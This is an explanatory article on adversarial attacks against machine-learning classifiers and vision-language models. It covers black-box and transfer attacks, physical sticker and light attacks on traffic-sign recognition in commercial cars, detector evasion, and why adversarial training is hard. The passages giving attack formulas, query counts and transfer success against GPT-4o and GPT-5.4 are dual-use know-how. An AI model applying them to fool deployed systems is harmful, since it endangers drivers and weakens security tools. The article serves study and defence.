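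Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Which attack failed depended on the model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one model with 89.48% robust accuracy, while the same method with the other loss reduced it to 0.00%. On another model, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

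These results limit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture but don't refute it. On their own CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD examples, the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack each left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, and all four parts together left 44.04%. Ordinary PGD had left about 47%. So PGD was nearly as good as its successors on this network, which had informative gradients, but it greatly overestimated the robustness of networks that lacked them.

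AutoAttack still measures robustness at only one perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robustness as a curve across budgets. They use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so a single run on each image shows the budget at which the model starts to fail. One of these attacks is a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and widens it after each failure. They build an ensemble from a pool of seven methods, with optional restarts and targets, by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per query. A query here means one forward or backward pass through the network.

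The attack ensembles were built using 17 robust models and tested on 13 others for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each method was scored by how close its curve came to the best the whole pool of attacks could achieve. With 4,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on eight of the 13 models in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), 12 in ℓ2 and nine in ℓ∞. With 12,000 queries, the counts were 13, 12 and 10. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its standard budget.

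The gains are small for the ℓ∞ norm, at less than one percentage point on every model, but reach nearly five points for ℓ2. The comparison may also favor the new ensembles, because the best achievable curve comes from their own pool of attacks and Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets.

The curve itself is probably the more useful addition. When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ℓ2 ranking. A defence that leads at ε = 0.5 may therefore fall behind against an attacker who can make slightly larger perturbations.

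### Working from the network's answers

An attacker who can only send queries cannot access the network's gradient. How hard the attack is depends on whether the network returns scores or just a label.

With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The crudest way is to change one input value at a time and watch the score. For an ImageNet picture that takes about 150,000 queries per gradient, and an attack needs many gradients. A cheaper way is to add and subtract small random patterns u₁ to uₙ and compute

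estimate = 1/(2σn) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the patterns. A pattern that raises the loss gets a positive weight and one that lowers it gets a negative weight, so the average points roughly along the gradient.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used an estimate of this kind to run PGD. Earlier attacks had needed millions of queries to force a chosen label on an ImageNet classifier. The new attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that returns only the top few labels, with scores whose meaning is unexplained. It still needed many queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the number for one Google Cloud Vision example at about 20,000, with an ℓ∞ budget of a tenth of the pixel range.

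An attacker can also search at random, without estimating the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, then add it to the image or subtract it, depending on which helps the attack. The method can be written in fewer than 20 lines of code.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses changes chosen to suit convolutional networks. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide that shift each colour value up or down by ε. Then it picks a square at a random position, gives each colour channel inside it a random shift of +ε or −ε, and queries the network for its scores. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, much as Auto-PGD's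 steps do.

Throughout the attack, almost every value stays at the edge of the budget, where the first-order rule places the strongest ℓ∞ perturbation. On ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries and a 99.8% success rate for Square Attack on a ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05. That budget is about three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet.

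When the network returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing from most queries, because small changes far from the decision boundary leave the label the same. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the network already gets wrong, often one very different from the original, and work back towards the original.

The earlier Boundary Attack did this by a random walk. It proposed small moves towards the original image, kept those that preserved the wrong label and threw the rest away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the discarded answers. Their attack repeats three operations:

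1. It finds a point on the boundary between the wrong image and the original by repeatedly halving the distance between them.
2. It tries many small random changes around that point. It adds up the changes that give the wrong label, subtracts those that give the correct one, and takes the average as an estimate of the gradient's direction.
3. It steps in that direction, further into the wrong class, and then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

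Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated direction approaches the true one as the random changes shrink, provided the point lies on the boundary and the network is smooth there.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks that see scores need only dozens of queries, while those that see only labels need thousands. The 401 queries above suggest that dozens are too few for some models. Needing fewer queries still matters to an attacker who pays for each one or has to stay under a rate limit, and a service can also watch for long runs of nearly identical images.

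Label-only attacks also end on the boundary, where rounding is most likely to undo them. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compared two attacks on a ResNet-50 that alter pictures through an image generator. After 360 queries per picture, the label-only attack cut accuracy to 37.9%. Further queries brought the pictures closer to the originals, but accuracy rose to 45.2% because many of the pictures reverted to the correct label when saved as ordinary image files. The attack that used the classifier's scores cut accuracy to 20.8% with 360 queries and to 10.3% with 720.

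### Borrowing the direction from another network

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by running a white-box attack on a substitute model and sending the resulting adversarial example to the target. This works only if the two models share sensitive directions.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many of these directions two networks share. For each MNIST digit image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that fooled one network, then tried the same perturbations on another. Each perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of at most 5, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. They tested two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. On average, 44.28 directions per image fooled the first network, and 24.87 of those also fooled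 the second. A random mixture of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

These figures are consistent with the earlier result that a ten-class network has at most ten directions that affect its scores to first order, because Tramèr and colleagues' directions all have a component along the same gradient. If the budget is s times the distance at which a perturbation along the gradient changes the label, about s² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a large enough component along the gradient to change it too. A budget of five times that distance, for example, allows about 25. The number of directions therefore depends heavily on the budget, and finding 44 doesn't mean that the network has 44 separate weaknesses.

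Two convolutional networks shared much less. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 15.18 directions that fooled the first network, and only 2.24 of them also fooled the second. Random mixtures of directions still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

They explain transfer by how close the models' decision boundaries are to each other. From each test input they moved in three kinds of direction (towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and at random) and recorded where each model changed its label. For most pairs of models, including pairs of quite different types, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. In one case, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and 0.32 from the second network's boundary. An attacker who moves somewhat past the first boundary has therefore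 probably crossed the second too. Raising Carlini and Wagner's κ serves the same purpose, since it pushes an example deeper into the wrong class, but it requires a larger perturbation.

Some researchers doubt that adversarial perturbations lie in a shared subspace. Mądry and colleagues found perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, and concluded that a subspace around the gradient does not capture the variety of possible attacks. For each of three CIFAR-10 images, *PubDef* (2023) took 264 adversarial examples made on other models and tested whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation. It found some evidence of this for examples made on robustly trained models, but three images are too few for a firm conclusion.

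Transfer can also fail outright, even between two models that are both accurate and easy to fool on the same task. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which this happened between linear and quadratic models. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples, adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, while those made on the new one fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

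An attacker does better with several substitute models than with one, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any single model. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 ImageNet models and used a few queries to the target to adjust how much weight each one got. It changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. The 20,000-query attack on the same service had the harder task of producing a chosen label, but much of the difference in queries comes from the substitutes.

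### Making vision-language models misdescribe a picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker tries to make it describe the picture incorrectly. The developers of the best-known commercial models keep the weights private, so most attacks on these models rely on transfer.

The usual substitute is an open image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. The attacker alters the picture until its summary moves away from the original picture's summary, or towards that of another picture. If the commercial model's encoder responds to similar directions, the model's language component receives a misleading summary.

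*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested several such methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Every method used several encoders at once and randomly transformed the picture during the search, so that the result would depend less on any one encoder. An earlier method, VT-Attack, succeeded on 64.3% of pictures with GPT-4o and 63.7% with GPT-5.4. Another, Attack-Bard, succeeded on 45.7% and 53.3%. The paper's new attack did better than both on these two models and on a third commercial one. On this evidence, GPT-5.4 was no harder to mislead than the older GPT-4o.

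A March 2025 paper cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports higher success rates, above 90%, against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which are also OpenAI models. The two sets of results are hard to compare because a success rate depends on the perturbation budget, as it does for classifiers, and also on the rule for deciding when a description is wrong. Requiring the model to describe a named target that isn't in the picture is a stricter test than requiring it to get some details wrong.

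Examples in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) show how much that rule matters. Given altered photographs, commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5, described a "painterly" texture, blurred figures or a swirling, dream-like filter. One answer still described three people around what appeared to be a grill. An answer that mentions a strange filter fails to describe the scene, but it does indicate that something is wrong with the picture, unlike the output of the classifier that mistook the panda for a gibbon.

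## Do these attacks work, and are they used, outside the laboratory?

The attacks described so far mostly change numbers in an image file. An attacker who wants a car to misclassify a road sign usually can't edit that file. They can change the sign, but the car's camera then produces the pixels, from wherever the car is.

### Making a perturbation survive the camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe what makes physical attacks difficult. The distance and angle to a sign change as a car approaches, and light and weather vary. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. A camera may fail to register a very faint pattern, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in the computed pattern.

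Their method looks for one perturbation δ that works across all these conditions. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

J is a loss that shrinks as the output of the network f gets closer to the attacker's chosen label y*. The photographs xᵢ show real signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and include copies that the researchers randomly cropped or brightened. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to fit the sign in each photograph. The mask M is one where the attacker may place a sticker and zero elsewhere, and λ sets the weight given to the perturbation's size. NPS is a penalty for unprintable colours. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so a printable colour adds nothing.

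The average matters most because, as with universal perturbations, it favours directions that work across many images. This usually makes the perturbation larger and more visible. Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

Researchers tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign against a network they had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign. From 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, the network read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second network, trained mainly on German signs, the attack succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

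These were white-box attacks, and the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign lined up as expected. When they cropped less carefully, the attacks produced the chosen label in an average of 70% of pictures on the first network and 60% on the second. A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene before it can read it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an early dispute on this point. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that realistic changes of viewpoint defeat physical attacks. Others then built attacks that survived such changes, but Lu and colleagues showed that the best detectors of the time still recognised the stop sign with stickers. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to a detector.

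### Patches, posters and light

An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible region that the attacker fills with whatever printable colours work best, usually averaging over positions and viewpoints as before. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. If the gradient's entries were all the same size, shifting that 5% by half the brightness range would move a score about 1.6 times as far as shifting every value by 4/255. The first-order rule is unreliable over such large steps, but this estimate suggests why a patch can work while leaving 95% of the picture unchanged. The patch's changes also exceed the usual ℓ∞ budget many times over, so robust accuracy within that budget doesn't measure resistance to patches.

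*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews many attacks of this kind. One team stuck a printed patch on a car's bonnet and hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used detector. Another used a pattern like a QR code to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors. Patches that looked like dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer left, and road posters made detectors report objects that weren't there.

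Some attacks rely on light. In one test that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another team used LEDs that flickered too fast for people to notice. Because many cameras record an image line by line, the flicker appeared as stripes across the sign. A third team made reflective patches that stand out only when headlights hit them at night. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to touch each object.

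### Tests on cars that people can buy

Attacks that fool research models may not work on cars sold to the public. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The printed signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models. They rebuilt three published attacks that aimed to hide a sign from the car and had already transferred between models in physical tests. They computed each attack, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on two open detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign and, with three attacks and two detectors, 30 combinations. The researchers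 drove towards each sign at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, three times per combination.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest transfer rate of the three in the original papers (18.9%), so success between research models did not reliably predict success on cars.

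Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but to make the car detect a false sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack's success at each is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout the approach 35% of the time. An attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time at each moment produces at least one during the approach 65% of the time.

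When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some white-box hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack. The car tests covered only hiding attacks, so they don't show how the same cars would respond to false signs, which memory should make easier to plant.

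The 6.67% is best read as the success rate of existing attacks used unchanged. An attacker who rented the car and adjusted the stickers after each failure might do better. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands and they tested only one model from each of four.

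### Stripes that change an obstacle's distance

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in a different task, judging distance. A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift.

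A repeated pattern makes it easy to match the wrong points. If two cameras are 20 cm apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between their images. If stripes on the obstacle repeat every 5 pixels and the system matches each stripe with its neighbour, the measured shift becomes 25 or 15 pixels, and the obstacle seems to be 8 or 13.3 metres away.

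Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern could cause such an error if it was well placed.

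The announcement gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how reliable the attack is. But it gives some reason to doubt that physical attacks need expertise, since Rampazzi points out that the same errors can arise naturally, for example from a striped fence. The team's defences, tested in simulation and on a real vehicle, target the faulty matching instead of adding more striped examples to the training data.

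### Files and traffic that still have to work

An altered program, like the malicious PDFs in the early tests, still has to work. Many security classifiers read features of a file, such as counts or sizes, rather than the file itself. An attacker can use gradients to find features that better evade the classifier, but *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this helps only if they can build a working file with those features.

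Attacking a deployed classifier is sometimes easy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on the antivirus product Cylance, which used a list to recognise harmless software and reduce false alarms. Outsiders worked out the list from their own copy of the product and added text from it to malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. The added text didn't have to do anything. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the early word attacks on spam filters.

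Network-intrusion detectors are harder to test realistically. Many classify summaries of connections, which record things like duration and bytes sent. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) trained 15 kinds of detector on such summaries, ran eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump, on one neural network, and tried the results on the other detectors. On average, 56% of the altered malicious records passed as normal. Retraining the detectors with adversarial examples included reduced the average to 25%.

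| Attack | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 3% |
| PGD | 5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ℓ∞ version | 39% |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries | 44% |

An ensemble of adversarially trained models did much better, with an average attack success rate of 3%, though ZOO still succeeded 27% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 41%, but the detection rates in its results imply about 56%.

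These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Alatawi used the same eight attacks for training and testing, and computed all of them on the undefended network, so none was adapted to the retrained detectors. A separate classifier could also recognise the examples from FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO almost perfectly. This suggests that each of these attacks leaves a trace, which the retrained detectors may have learned to spot.

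The figures may also overstate the threat, because the attacks altered the summaries and not the traffic. A real intruder would have to send packets that produce the altered summary and still carry out the intrusion, and some of the altered summaries may describe connections that can't exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical here for this reason, and also because intruders don't have the detector's gradients and nobody designs these detectors to answer outsiders' queries.

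### Do real attackers bother?

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

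The group included Goodfellow, who led the panda work. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an altered input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers design images from scratch, and malware authors encrypt their code. None of these attackers starts from a randomly chosen input and keeps the change within a small limit, as the standard robustness test assumes.

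Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades.

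Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers measure the effort behind an attack poorly. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and counting queries doesn't measure the hours they spent. A model is also usually only one part of a system. Facebook's spam defence, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries.

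However, according to Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, a security vendor's guide, phishing kits deliberately blur a page or shift its colours too slightly for a person to notice. These changes can defeat tools that compare screenshots with known login pages. Such a page fits the definition of an adversarial example, even if its author found the change by guessing. There is therefore much better evidence that attackers rarely compute gradients than that they rarely use adversarial examples.

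### What is on record

Published searches have found no confirmed case of a criminal using gradients to evade a deployed classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues found none up to early 2023, and in May 2026 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding for network intrusions.

Looser definitions of a real-world attack give higher counts. Raff and colleagues started from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases that had no further documentation or used purely human methods, then added some well-known research papers, for a total of eight supposedly real-world cases. These include the Cylance attack, a similar evasion of ProofPoint's spam filter, a copied translation model, a leaked face-recognition dataset, and a hat with a printed patch that hinders face recognition. Raff and colleagues conclude that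 such cases often don't meet a basic requirement for a real attack, that someone acted with malice against a working system. In the Cylance case, for example, the people who found the weakness reported it to the company.

Simple evasion by real criminals is much better documented. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses 100 phishing pages that got past a security company's commercial machine-learning detector and were released with the company's help. The paper explains why finding no gradient attacks is weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Nobody can tell from a finished page how its author arrived at it, and the only way to be sure is to ask them. A successful evasion may also go unnoticed, or look like an ordinary mistake by the classifier. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with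 "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### Why plan for the worst case anyway?

One reason is that a defender usually has to release a model first, and the attacker can then study it and adapt. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who could move second would have a large advantage, because a new model can learn to recognise the inputs that any fixed method of attack produces. Past attacks are therefore an unreliable guide to what someone will try against the next model.

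Automation also makes attacks easier. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* says that optimisation methods let an attacker produce adversarial examples on a large scale, and all of Alatawi's attacks came from a ready-made software library. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that even without gradients, an attacker can automate a random search against a malware detector.

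The payoff matters as well. Classifiers that approve loans or pass files without human review can turn a wrong label directly into money or access. Raff and colleagues compare the cost of an ordinary model with that of a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs. If training costs nothing extra, their equation makes the robust model worthwhile when its loss of accuracy is smaller than

pkA ÷ (1 − p + pk),

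where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and k is the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. With A = 95%, p = 1% and k = 1, the defender should accept a loss of less than one percentage point. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points. The equation favours robustness, since it assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on normal inputs. Even so, much of the disagreement comes down to p and k, which vary enormously between applications and which few defenders know.

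Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. They recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to send queries, adding hand-written rules and retraining regularly. They make exceptions for models that thieves have already copied and for products that customers run on their own machines, where an attacker can take the model apart. A car that anyone can rent seems close to this second group, at least for an attacker willing to spend time on it.

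Defenders who plan for the worst case don't have to treat every error alike. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, note that passing malware as harmless is much worse than the reverse, and they train networks to resist mainly the most harmful errors. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all apply to AI systems in industry, but that researchers often give the attacker information that real attackers rarely have.

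### How official guidance treats the threat

The main US government reference is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025. It would class both altered road signs and disguised malware as evasion. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the taxonomy places evasion under predictive AI and has a separate branch for generative AI that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. It also sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and lists mitigations for each type, including adversarial training.

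The guidance is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, but NIST describes it as voluntary, so it doesn't require a carmaker or antivirus company to test for evasion. When NIST released an earlier edition, it warned that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems, according to SecurityWeek.

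## Why can a defender not train on every possible attack?

A defender can add altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data, and the classifier might learn to withstand perturbations close to those it has seen. But an image with thousands of values can change in far too many directions for the data to cover every perturbation an attacker could choose.

### Counting the directions

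Suppose a defender wants to train on enough directions around one CIFAR-10 image that any direction an attacker picks lies within 60 degrees of one of them. This standard is lax because, to first order, a step at 60 degrees to the gradient changes a score only half as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

Each training direction covers a cap, the set of all directions within 60 degrees of it. On a circle, a cap takes up a third of the circumference, so three directions are enough. On an ordinary sphere it takes up a quarter of the surface, so the defender needs at least four. The share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. To see how fast, take a ball of radius 1 and keep only the part within 60 degrees of the training direction, which looks like an ice-cream cone with a rounded top. The cone's share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the surface. The cone also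 fits inside a smaller ball, centred halfway along its axis, with a radius of sin 60°, or about 0.866. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cap's share is at most (sin 60°)ⁿ. For a CIFAR-10 image, the defender therefore needs at least

(1 ÷ sin 60°)³⁰⁷² ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹¹ directions.

Even if the allowed angle is 80 degrees, at which a training step has only about 17% of the gradient's effect, the minimum is above 10²⁰. AI Village's blog post *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* reaches a similar conclusion by counting the possible versions of an image. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so choosing whether to flip the lowest bit of each one gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, versions.

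Very few of the directions in which an image can be changed do much damage, so a defender who picks directions blindly will mostly miss the damaging ones. Those also differ between images and change as training changes the weights.

### Why random noise is no substitute

A defender might try to sample the directions by adding random noise to the training images. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how often random noise changes a label that an attack can change. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a network for each. In the vast majority of these problems, a simple gradient attack could change the label of more than 80% of the images. For every image whose label the attack could change, the researchers tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples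 of the attack's length.

When the noise was twice as long as the attack, fewer than 1.5% of test images in each problem had their label changed by any of the 2,000 perturbations. At five times the length, the share was typically below 5%. At ten times, when people could hardly make out the objects, it ranged from 5% to 59%. Even then, most perturbations left the label unchanged. For example, only 83 of the 2,000 changed the label of one cat picture, and four changed the label of one aeroplane picture.

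The journal version, from 2024, adds a theorem and larger images. Sutton and colleagues consider an image at distance a from a flat decision boundary and draw noise evenly from a ball of radius r around it. They prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − a²/r²)^(n/2).

If a CIFAR-10 image is a distance a from the decision boundary, random noise of length up to 2a has about a 10⁻¹⁹² chance of reaching the boundary. Noise of length 2a reaches it only if it points within 60 degrees of the shortest route, which is why the same factor appears here as in the covering count. For noise of length up to r = 10a, the chance is about one in ten million.

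Large noise changed the CIFAR-10 networks' classifications much more often than this formula predicts. Real boundaries curve, and the attack followed a single gradient direction, so the true distance to the boundary was probably shorter than the measured distance. The effect of dimension is still clear on ImageNet, where the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images, but noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation changed the classification of only 2.5% of those.

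Training with noise didn't help much either. Sutton and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of the two-class problems while adding noise of up to the full brightness range to every pixel. The share of test images vulnerable to attack rose on five problems and fell on four. Accuracy on unaltered images fell on all nine, including a drop from 95.8% to 74.6% in distinguishing ships from trucks.

### Searching with the gradient

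Adversarial training avoids the count by looking for one bad perturbation per image instead of covering all of them. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over training pairs (x, y) of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the developer takes a small batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, makes an ordinary training update on the altered images and moves on to the next batch. Each search uses the current weights, because a perturbation that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer fool it.

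The inner search is feasible because one gradient computation covers all 3,072 input values at once, so the defender doesn't have to try directions one by one. Ten PGD steps take ten gradient computations per image, whereas the blind approach would have to try 10¹⁹¹ directions.

The outer update changes the weights, which also changes the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, lets the developer ignore this second change when computing the gradient. If δ* is the single worst perturbation for the current weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. Because δ* already maximizes the loss, shifting it slightly makes almost no difference to the loss.

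Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which a deep network's loss is not. Mądry and colleagues instead assume a smooth loss and acknowledge that ReLUs break this assumption. They argue that the conclusion still holds well enough in practice.

More seriously, PGD can miss the worst perturbation in the budget, as it did with some settings on the toy classifier. Training on the example PGD found improves the network against that example and nearby ones, but does not guarantee protection against a worse example in another corner of the budget.

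How well adversarial training protects a network depends on how it searches for attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step FGSM examples classified 87% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.01% under a 20-step PGD attack. According to AI Village, such a failure can arise when the network learns a steep gradient in a harmless direction, so the single step follows that direction and never produces a real adversarial example to train on.

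### Changes the defender did not list

Even a perfect inner search covers only the perturbations in the stated budget. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left is barely noticeable to a person, but it changes the values at every sharp edge by far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. Rotations, colour shifts and patches can also exceed the budget. A defender can train on each of these too, but making a classifier more resistant to one kind of change may make it less resistant to another.

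In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong value, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and d weak values that lean slightly towards the label. If d is 3,072 and each weak value has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.036 in the label's direction, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

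An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.072 can barely change the strong value, but can shift every weak value so that it tends to indicate the wrong class. An ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of all the changes, can use a budget of 2 to flip the strong value, but the same budget barely changes the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong value therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the weak values resists only the ℓ1 attack.

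Combining the strong and weak values doesn't help. After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive input has a strong value that usually points to "positive" and weak values that lean negative. After the ℓ1 attack, a negative input looks exactly the same. Whatever label a classifier gives such inputs, it is wrong about one of the two groups, so its error rate averaged over both attacks can't be lower than 50%. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. They caution that real data is much more complicated, so the theorem may explain the trade-off in real networks but doesn't prove that they must have it.

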